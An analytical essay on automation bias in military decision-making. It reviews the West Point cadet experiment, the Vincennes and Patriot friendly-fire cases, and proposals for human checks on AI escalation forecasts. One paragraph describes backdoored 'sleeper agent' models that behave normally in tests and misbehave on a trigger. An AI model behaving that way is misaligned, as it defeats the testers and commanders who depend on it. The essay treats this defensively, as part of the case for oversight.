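Bad advice from a language model or other software does harm only if people act on it. Officers can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Researchers have seldom tested military people for either. In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets for both at the US Military Academy at West Point. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares the cadets with 702 young members of the public.

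### The aircraft-identification test

The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations. The course director invited 529 of them by email and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The public group came from a 2022 survey in nine countries. The researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. The test went as follows:

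1. Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned at once whether they were right.
2. They then identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.
3. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".
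4. They saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it.

The researchers randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so the advice was right only about half the time, even from an adviser with extensive testing. In a ninth of the rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made little difference to them. Neither the described testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference to the public group.

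The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

### Why the error rates double

The paper also gives predicted error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. It does not explain why these are about twice the first pair, but judging by the numbers of rounds, the denominators seem to differ. The denominator for the first pair seems to include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right, while the adjusted rates use only rounds with wrong advice.

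| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people followed wrong AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% of 516 | 9.0% of 1,592 |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds, if they were half the total | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted prediction | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates calculated with halved denominators are so close to the adjusted predictions that the adjustment itself probably changed little. A commander who wants to know how often bad advice gets past an officer should use the higher figures. The cadets' figure is imprecise because it rests on about 20 mistakes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

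A more serious problem is that the figures for rejecting correct advice probably count everyone who kept their first answer, including people who already agreed with the advice. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, their 229 rejections would mean they rejected it 89% of the time. That is hard to believe, because they got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so their first answer would usually have matched the correct advice. The paper also says its measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The 44–45% is therefore poor evidence that officers refuse good advice, or that cadets refuse it as often as civilians do.

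### Whether training explains the cadets' results

The paper suggests that military education helped the cadets, though it acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The cadets did know more about AI. About 14% answered both of the survey's quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full public sample. They were also more sceptical. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public.

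Yet neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether a participant was a cadet. Some other difference between the cadets and the public group may have mattered. The cadets all attended one American academy, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public group. They also took the test three years later, when chatbots were familiar.

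The cadets were also much better at the task. The public group identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by accepting advice, so some of what the paper calls automation bias may have been sensible. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups, since it remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

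The design also rewarded cadets for keeping their own answers. Suppose a cadet is right 77% of the time, the advice is right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the cadet is right 77% of the time. If the advice were right 90% of the time, the cadet would be right in only 27% of disagreements. The experiment shows that cadets resist bad advice, but it is weaker evidence that they know when to defer to the machine.

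### Nine thousand people and a little knowledge

The public group was a small part of a study of 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that study in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to examine why people change their answers, with the same aircraft task and the same kinds of advice. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single index of AI background. The table shows the predicted chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice.

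| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve from the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to defer to AI than no introduction would.

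The right-hand end of the curve is uncertain because few participants scored that high. Three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached about 0.9. Because a switch could be right or wrong, the peak of 25% measures reliance on the advice rather than mistakes.

Other influences were small. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points. People who had done well during practice switched slightly less. Together with age, sex, education and country, these factors accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in switching. A headquarters could not use a questionnaire about such factors to pick out officers who would check a machine's advice properly.

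### What senior officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers much closer to high command in October 2023. They were students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55, and the military will draw its generals and admirals from this group. He used a conjoint experiment, in which each participant rates several scenarios whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how each feature affects the ratings.

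The officers imagined that the US Army had adopted a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong adversary. They rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian casualties rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
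| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy replaces partial human control | −0.09 |
| The AI collects intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| Its contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

The number of soldiers saved also affected trust. The other two features made no clear difference: whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, and which other countries had adopted it.

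These officers seem unlikely to accept whatever a machine recommended. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which would be algorithm aversion if the officer acted on it. But Lushenko measured stated trust, and people may behave differently when given an actual recommendation. In his scenarios, he also told officers how many civilians the technology had killed, which nobody can know when checking a forecast.

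Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology already in use in a war, not advice about whether to start one. Of the findings, the effect of precision on trust probably applies best to such advice. However, nuclear crises are too rare for anyone to measure the precision of escalation estimates, so an officer who wants a precision figure before trusting a system may get one for a different task, such as recognising tanks.

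### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account.

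According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. They thought a fighter was descending towards them. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports his finding that the airliner was at 10,000 feet and climbing, inside its air corridor. According to ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' oral histories, the airliner was also transmitting on the civilian identification channel, though it did not answer the ship's radio challenges.

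The computer had the right data, but the crew got it wrong. They apparently believed the data showed an attack, and do not seem to have knowingly overruled the computer. Telling such a crew to trust the system more would not have helped, because they thought they were already acting on what it showed.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The display changes suited the fault better than the testing did. No one faced disciplinary action, and a covering memo in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) calls for withdrawing an administrative censure.

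The usual example of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that one aircraft had been classified as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. It thought there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses:

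- The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defence systems, so a crew could be "very much alone".
- The batteries ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

According to Talbert, the crews in these incidents preferred the software's classifications to contrary human observations. The Board's unclassified summary mentions no such observations. An isolated crew may have had little other evidence to check the software's classification against. If so, being more sceptical would not have enabled them to identify the aircraft.

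The automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could be fatal. If they made two million observations, one error per million would endanger two friendly aircraft. The two aircraft and nine missiles make 11 engagements, which gives the 18% friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

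*What is Human in Judgment?* accepts that an operator who fires as trained may have no personal bias. It says that if senior officers tell staff, through standard procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. A survey of individual judgement cannot detect this error.

More human control is not always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The navy can defend that rule with the record of many launches, but there is no comparable record to justify deferring to an escalation estimate.

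### How officers lose the skill to check

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, often because a machine has taken over the work. An Army briefing on the Patriot incidents described a similar loss among Patriot control officers, who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

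This is evidence that skills fade, but not that automation made these officers' skills fade. They were out of practice because of what the army chose to train for, and in Iraq the batteries were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. Automation could have the same effect on intelligence analysts. An analyst who reads only a model's summaries for three years will have little recent practice in judging an intercept.

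The briefing also points to a problem with the Defense Science Board's main remedy, giving Patriot operators more control. Operators who have lost the skill to recognise a friendly aircraft may do no better than the software. The Board did ask for changes in training as well as new software and displays.

### How far the results reach

The cadets could find the right answer by looking at the aircraft, but nobody can directly observe whether an adversary intends to attack. The harder rounds were closer to that situation because the hidden feature could make the right answer impossible to determine, so the researchers left those rounds out of the error rates. In the larger study, people relied more on advice when the aircraft were harder to identify, so officers may rely on an escalation estimate more than the cadets relied on the AI.

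A real staff has more people to catch a mistake. If three officers each accepted 8.3% of wrong advice independently, only about one piece of wrong advice in 1,750 would get past all three. But the second officer usually knows that the first has approved the advice, and advice that looks convincing to one officer will probably look convincing to the others.

The experiment also left out missed warnings, since participants could change their answer only after receiving a recommendation. This matters greatly for attack forecasts. Suppose software misses 20 of 100 planned attacks, and analysts working alone would catch half of those 20. If the lack of a warning leads them to relax and catch only a fifth, the number of missed attacks rises from 10 to 16. A test that measured only the effect of bad advice would not count those six additional misses.

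Workload and habit could make the cadets' rate too optimistic. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, whereas an analyst might use the same system for months and find it nearly always right. The advice in the survey was right half the time, so the results cannot show how officers behave after many correct recommendations. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

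Cadets with an average age just under 23 are also poor stand-ins for theatre commanders. Experience might help, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Giving war college students the aircraft test would help separate the effects of seniority from those of attending West Point, though the results would still be weak evidence of how officers judge a crisis.

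### Remedies and the evidence for them

One simple remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Analysts who see the software's estimate of 70% first may settle on 60% and believe they reached it independently, whereas those who have already written down 30% will notice that the software's figure needs explaining.

The aircraft experiments cannot show how much recording an answer first helps, because every participant did it. It may have lowered the rate of automation bias in both groups. It may also have made people stick to their first answer, especially as the survey reminded them of it before their final choice.

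A direct test would show half the participants the advice first. If each half faced about 220 independent cases of wrong advice, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 18% to 9%. It would need about 440 cases in all, roughly 70% more than the 260 or so in the West Point cadets' easier rounds.

Telling the cadets that the adviser had been "extensively tested" raised their switching rate by 3.9 percentage points. This could not make them more accurate, because the advice given under that label was wrong just as often. In a real headquarters, the label would help if the testing covered the task at hand. But an officer could be badly misled if a system had passed tests on vehicle recognition and its makers cited those results to promote its forecasts of war.

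Explanations are a less certain way to reduce misplaced trust. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, also cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase it, especially among people who knew little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs prompt people to question an output and verify it independently. The paper gives no effect sizes for these designs.

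No one has measured the effect of training on the cadets either. The gap of about 10 percentage points between their adjusted error rate and the public's also reflects every other difference between the groups. West Point could learn more by testing cadets before and after a course on AI and comparing them with a second group that takes the course later.

Recording a judgement first every day would also keep analysts practising the skill they would need when the software is wrong or unavailable. Supervisors could use the written estimates to see whether that skill was fading. This advantage is also untested.

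## Proposals for who should do the checking

Any officer can write down an estimate before seeing the software's, but someone must also be assigned to find out why the two differ. Researchers and governments have proposed giving that kind of job to a named officer, a technical specialist, a separate team of analysts, an expert oversight body or an independent regulator. Another proposal would require staff to disclose the use of AI in nuclear option papers, so that leaders know what to ask about.

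Several of these ideas come from an Australian National University project on AI and decisions to go to war, which ran from 2022 to 2025 and was funded by the Australian defence department. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects the project's policy briefs. Each is only about a page long, so a headquarters would have to work out most of the details itself.

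### A named accountable officer

The simplest proposal is to make one person responsible for each output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate a specific individual in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They would also require the software to keep readable logs of its reasoning for that person to examine. Their proposal concerns targeting, but a command could apply it to the 70% forecast of a missile attack by having someone sign the forecast before the commander sees it.

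Australia already has a version of this rule. Its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require an "Accountable Officer" for AI-enabled functions. This official must document and accept a system's risks and limitations, and must explain them to any successor before handing over. The officer remains accountable even after delegating the work.

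The policy's examples of such officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who are responsible for equipment rather than for monitoring a crisis. The role passes to someone else as a system moves into service, so Australia could assign it to a duty officer, but the policy doesn't require that. Otherwise, the person accountable for the software may be off duty and elsewhere when the forecast appears.

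Britain has similarly given this responsibility to senior leaders. Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's component organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). They did so in response to *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the ministry's main policy on adopting AI. These officers can insist on good testing, which helps with validation, but a senior leader supervising a whole organisation will not read individual intercepts.

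Naming one person reduces the risk that everyone leaves the check to someone else. When *Keeping an Eye on AI* applied its oversight template to a hiring system with two official overseers, it found that responsibility could diffuse between them. It also warns against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. An officer who must sign the forecast but cannot withhold it would be in this position, serving mainly to take the blame.

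The same problem can arise when software limits the options. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a hazardous situation with six possible actions. A simulated AI left all six available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. *Don't blame me* raises the concern that such limits can make decisions safer while undermining the overseer's moral responsibility, which is a main reason for having a person there. The simulated AI was always right, but real software might remove a good option by mistake, so an accountable officer should be able to see what it removed before signing.

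### What a technical specialist can establish

Most accountable officers would need help to judge the software. The closest published proposal to putting a technical specialist on the command staff is a brief by Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Mitja Sienknecht in Erskine's collection. They discuss "integrators", the people who fit an AI tool into an organisation and need to understand both its developers and its users. Organisations often overlook this role or don't know it exists. They recommend minimum standards for integrators and regular discussions between developers, integrators and users, including after the tool is in use. They do not propose putting an integrator on duty in a headquarters, but a command could do so.

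The specialist would first check the data behind the 70% forecast. A feed may have stopped updating, the software may have counted one report twice, or an adversary may have fed it false sensor readings.

The next question is whether the developers tested the software in conditions like these. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learned to favour decisions consistent with existing doctrine and then met an enemy who used irregular tactics. If the test records cover only one type of launcher and the adversary has just introduced another, the specialist can say that nobody knows how reliable the 70% estimate is.

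The specialist can also rerun the forecast with one input removed at a time. The results might look like this, with invented figures.

| Input removed | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Social media posts | 69% |
| Satellite images of the launchers | 64% |
| One intercepted order | 32% |

The software has treated the intercept as multiplying the odds of attack by five. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and dividing by five gives 7 to 15, or 32%. The specialist can now tell the commander that the alarming part of the forecast depends on one message.

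The specialist cannot tell from the software or its logs whether the general who sent the order intends to carry it out, or whether the country's leader has approved an attack. Finding no fault is also weaker evidence than finding one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that this behaviour can persist through standard safety measures, so a specialist with little time is unlikely to find it.

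Even an ordinary fault may be hard to find without the vendor's help. Sarah Logan, in Erskine's collection, argues that the companies with the data to build large language models have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies. The agencies therefore cannot easily examine the data behind the models they buy. In another brief, the law professor Ashley Deeks recommends contracts that give a defence department good information about a system's data sets, training and limitations. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that staff be able to see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output.

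American rules for buying software do not guarantee any of this. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through the purchase of an imaginary AI targeting system and finds no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the programme enters its execution phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. A specialist could therefore join a staff and discover that the software cannot rerun a forecast without the intercept.

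There may also be too few specialists. Keeping one on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people once leave and training are included. A second post for a regional expert would double that. Several headquarters could share an on-call specialist, but that would be good enough only when commanders have hours rather than minutes to decide.

### Who prevails when the experts disagree

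Jenny Davis, a sociologist who contributed to Erskine's collection, thinks people with mainly technical skills are an inadequate human check on a decision to use force. She wants the core decision-makers to be "experts-in-the-loop", senior officers and intelligence specialists with enough technical training to understand what AI gives them. She argues that someone has to interpret the information and think through the consequences of acting on it, which requires knowledge of the subject.

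The intercepted order shows why she is right. A regional analyst may know that the same unit sends a similar order every autumn during an exercise. An intelligence officer may know that the adversary suspects the channel is monitored and could be using it to deceive. Neither fact is likely to be in the software's logs, but both experts would need the specialist to tell them which message to examine.

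Davis's design implies that the subject expert prevails in a disagreement. That makes sense when the experts disagree about what the adversary is doing, but less sense when they disagree about whether the software is working, because an analyst who agrees with its output may not want to hear that a feed has failed. A better rule would let each expert decide the questions they are qualified to answer.

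If the specialist finds that the satellite feed is two days old but the regional analyst still thinks 70% is about right, the staff should withdraw the software's figure and report 70% as the analyst's own judgement. Otherwise the commander will think that two sources agree, when one of them relied on old data. If the specialist finds no fault and the analyst thinks the true chance is 20%, the staff should lead the briefing with the analyst's estimate and present the software's figure and the reason for the difference alongside it.

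The specialist should be able to stop the staff from using a faulty number, but should have no power to declare the base safe, because the threat may be real even if the number is wrong. Petrov knew enough about the Soviet satellites to doubt their warning, but that knowledge could not rule out an attack.

Some disagreements will remain when time runs out, especially between two subject experts. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes automatic referral to a higher level. Junior staff would then not have to decide whether raising a doubt is worth annoying a superior. The commander still has to decide, but should hear the disagreement instead of a compromise figure that neither expert believes.

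### A separate cell that estimates first

Experts who work with the software every day may come to accept the assumptions built into it. Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy in Tokyo, recommends giving Australia's net assessment staff, who compare the strengths of rival states, a "challenge function" for intelligence that AI helped to produce. Heng, whose brief is also in Erskine's collection, wants governments to question such output routinely before any crisis.

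The brief does not require the challengers to make their own estimate first, but adding that step would protect them from automation bias. A small cell would read the original reports without seeing the software's forecast and write down a probability. If the cell wrote 30% and the software's forecast was 70%, the purpose would be to find out why they differ, and averaging them to 50% would defeat it.

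The software's odds are 7 to 3 and the cell's are 3 to 7, so they differ by a factor of about 5.4. The specialist has found that the intercept multiplies the software's odds by five. That one message could account for almost the whole disagreement, so the staff know which question to put to the regional analyst. The cell needs at least one source that the software doesn't have, because a forged intercept could fool both if they used only the same reports.

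The challenge cell should also ask whether the adversary is moving launchers because it fears being attacked. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help leaders recognise such fear by finding patterns that human analysts overlook, so the cell could use AI too. This is still only a suggestion, based on thought experiments about crises such as Able Archer.

The obvious objection to these checks is that they cause delay. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures for responsible AI weaken deterrence because they lengthen the time a state needs to respond. An adversary who knew that a check took three hours could plan a two-hour attack. But a cell that keeps its own estimate up to date has already done much of the work when the forecast arrives, so the check requires more staff but adds less delay. Neil Renic, a researcher at the University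 of Copenhagen, argues that some inefficiency is worth keeping anyway, because a system without slack breaks down when conditions change unexpectedly.

A bigger danger may be that the cell gradually becomes a formality. Erskine and Davis warn that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures by reducing the time for checks until people see them as redundant. This could easily happen after the cell and the software had nearly always agreed for a year.

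Supervisors can test whether a cell has stopped looking for faults by planting faulty forecasts without telling it. A team that misses half of such faults has about a 3% chance of catching five in a row, so a few tests would expose a cell that has stopped looking. The planted forecasts must never reach a commander as real ones. NORAD's experience with test data in 1979 suggests that this is a serious requirement.

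### Disclosing AI in nuclear option papers

These checkers can question the use of AI in an assessment only if they know about it. Shanahan wants American leaders to require, at a minimum, explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

The disclosure would work only if the first person to use the software wrote it and everyone who quoted the result kept it attached. A planner at Strategic Command cannot disclose that an analyst used a chatbot to summarise intercepts unless the analyst recorded it. Adding a line at the time takes seconds, whereas it might take days to reconstruct the history later.

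A general label such as "AI helped to prepare this paper" would soon be on almost everything, and readers would stop noticing it. A useful label would read, for example, "The claim that launchers are dispersing comes from a model's summary of 14 intercepts, and no analyst has read the originals." A presidential adviser would then know exactly what remains unchecked. The label could leave out how the intelligence agency obtained the intercepts, which should answer part of the secrecy objection.

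Disclosure does not verify anything by itself. Its value depends on the reader having time to act on the warning, and Shanahan accepts that there may not be time in a crisis. He therefore wants senior leaders to order studies now of the ways AI could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous.

### An expert oversight body

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht argues that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility for its recommendation, and that so many people contribute to the recommendation that no single person seems responsible either. Sienknecht suggests that people should take "proxy responsibility" for what the machine decides, with an AI oversight body creating the conditions for this.

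According to the brief in Erskine's collection, the body would be part of the military's organisation, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems, and would advise those deciding whether to use force. Its members would include decision-makers, developers, integrators, lawyers, ethicists and people from civil society. Sienknecht also sees it as a form of democratic oversight.

The wide membership makes the body hard to use in a crisis. Members without security clearance could not see the intercept, and a smaller group with clearance would provide less of the democratic oversight that Sienknecht wants. Developers could explain the software, but they should not vote on whether it is reliable. If a dozen people advise jointly, there may again be nobody responsible, unless the body names a member to answer for each piece of advice.

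Britain's experience suggests that an ethics panel could play a more practical role by deciding in advance whether option papers should include software forecasts at all. The UK Ministry of Defence has such a panel, with members from defence, academia, industry and civil society. It helped develop the ministry's ethical principles for AI and has reviewed draft policy and real cases. It had met ten times by the 2025 report, which is too infrequent for judging forecasts that commanders need the same day.

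### A regulator modelled on civil nuclear safety

Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, engineers at the Australian National University, suggest that governments consider an independent regulator for AI that supports decisions to use force. In their brief for Erskine's project, trained experts would assess each system's risks and identify events that require a new assessment, such as a change of model. The regulator would make sure that these assessments took place and that the military applied the remedies. Assaad and Williams offer the control of hazardous technologies such as nuclear power as a starting point.

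In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) explain how the nuclear method might work. They want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million a year, but do not propose a standing regulator. For comparison, by 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark for reactors of less than one large radioactive release per million years of operation.

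The regulator could let each command decide how to meet the limit. The Commission illustrates this approach with skydiving, where a regulator could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying the device that opens it. A command could likewise choose a specialist, a separate cell or something else, as long as the combination kept the risk low enough.

An event tree is a way to calculate that risk. It starts with a failure and multiplies the chances that each safeguard also fails. Saltini and Pan use the example of an AI system that invents threat data. With invented numbers, suppose this happens once a year. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100, operators fail to notice it 1 time in 100, and leaders launch on the resulting recommendation 1 time in 1,000:

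1 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 a year

This one failure uses up the entire limit. If the operators see only a screen that repeats the invented data, and so miss half of the errors instead of 1 in 100, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000 a year. That is fifty times the limit, even though a person is still in the loop.

The numbers would be hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 1 fault in 100, a testing office would need about 300 trials with no misses. The historical record is also too short to confirm the overall figure. After about eighty years without an accidental nuclear launch, the risk could still be as high as 3.7% a year at the same level of confidence. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to human and organisational factors, and that governments may find they cannot calculate the risk with confidence. They think the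 attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

A less ambitious American proposal keeps the checking inside the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* would have the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command apply a common risk assessment. Both might want to use the systems they were judging, the kind of arrangement Odom criticised after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The proposal's testing plan is stronger, with simulated attacks on the software and trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

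Secrecy makes outside regulation harder, but not necessarily impossible. The Australian Department of Defence notes that an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security already oversees the country's defence intelligence agencies and in 2024 issued a preliminary inquiry into agencies' use of AI. A nuclear-armed state could give a similar office access to its warning and planning software. The office would also need the power to stop a command from using a system, or its assessments might become another formality.

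### Six hours and six minutes

In the opening illustration, the forecast gives a 70% chance of a missile attack on an air base within six hours. The ranked responses are to strike the launchers first, disperse the aircraft and raise air defences, or warn the other government privately. The table compares what each design could contribute in those six hours with what it could contribute if the same forecast arrived only six minutes before the expected attack.

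| Design | Six hours | Six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable officer | Questions the staff, looks for missing options, then signs or holds the forecast | Can only mark it as unverified |
| Technical specialist | Checks the feeds, reruns the forecast and calls the vendor | Reads an automatic test, if someone has built one |
| Separate cell | Makes a fresh estimate and traces the difference | Gives its latest standing estimate |
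| Oversight body | A few cleared members might advise by secure phone | Contributes only rules it has already written |
| Disclosure | Directs checkers to passages that nobody has verified | Gives one line of warning |
| Regulator | Has already limited what staff may use the software for | The same |

With six hours available, the specialist could identify the intercept within the first hour, while the cell finished its own estimate. The regional analyst would then compare the order with those from earlier exercises, and the intelligence staff could request a new image of the launchers. These checks don't have to delay the second response. Dispersing the aircraft uses fuel and reduces readiness somewhat, but the commander can reverse it, so it can start before the checks are complete. A private warning could also go out early if political leaders agree.

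Suppose the analyst decides that the order is probably part of an exercise, and the staff settle on an estimate of 30%. The risk is still too high to leave the aircraft on the runway. The check matters most for the first-ranked option, because a commander who might have struck at 70% has much less reason to do so at 30%. If the new image instead showed crews preparing missiles to fire, the estimate would rise, and the commander would have evidence from outside the software.

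The six-minute version leaves almost no time for this. If the staff need two minutes to notice the forecast and reach the commander, and the commander needs one to give an order, three minutes remain for all the checks combined. A specialist could report that a feed had failed, but no one could properly interpret a disputed intercept. The accountable officer's signature would show only that somebody had seen the number.

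The base can still raise its air defences, move people into shelters and launch any aircraft that already have crews aboard. A warning might reach the other government, though probably not in time for a reply. Striking the launchers would mean starting a war on an unverified forecast. Even if the software were perfectly calibrated, about three of every ten strikes ordered on such forecasts would hit a country that was not about to attack.

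Benjamin Zala of Monash University, writing in Erskine's collection, recommends that militaries limit their uses of AI-assisted warning data. He considers it suitable for calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack. Applied to escalation estimates, his principle would let commanders take protective measures on an unverified forecast, but not strike first. If an adversary then launched missiles, satellites and radars could detect them, and commanders would be responding to a launch instead of a prediction.

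Under such a rule, if the forecast was right, the base may lose aircraft that an early strike would have saved. A government can weigh that loss in advance against the harm of an unnecessary war, for instance with the Board's method of weighting both probability and harm. No staff could apply that method carefully in three minutes.

### Checks to finish before a crisis

*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from the slower work of enforcing rules and contracts or using evidence from many cases to redesign a system. With six minutes left, only real-time oversight is possible, and it depends on preparations other people have already made.

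The military has to get access to the software before it signs the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to agree. The contract should give the military the ability to rerun a forecast without a chosen input, and it should require a record of the model version in use. Engineers can then automate the reruns so that each forecast appears with the input it depends on most.

Testing also has to happen before an alert, because the specialist needs a list of the conditions in which the software has worked and nobody can produce one during the alert. In her brief, Deeks advises states to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people, since an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. A testing office can compare the accuracy of software and people at target recognition but not at predicting nuclear escalation, which is a reason to decide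 beforehand that escalation forecasts will never be enough to justify an attack.

Commands should also settle lines of authority in advance. Each shift needs to know who can withdraw a faulty figure, who takes over if that person is absent, and how to raise a disagreement with the commander. Staff should practice using these powers in exercises, since a captain who has never held back a forecast is unlikely to do so during a real alert.

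Exercises can also measure how much time a check needs. Renic suggests using virtual reality to vary the speed of decisions and find the point at which people lose real control. A headquarters could plant faulty forecasts and give its staff two hours to find the fault, then thirty minutes, then ten. If they usually find it in thirty minutes and almost never in ten, the commander will know to treat any forecast with a six-minute deadline as unverified, even if someone has signed it.
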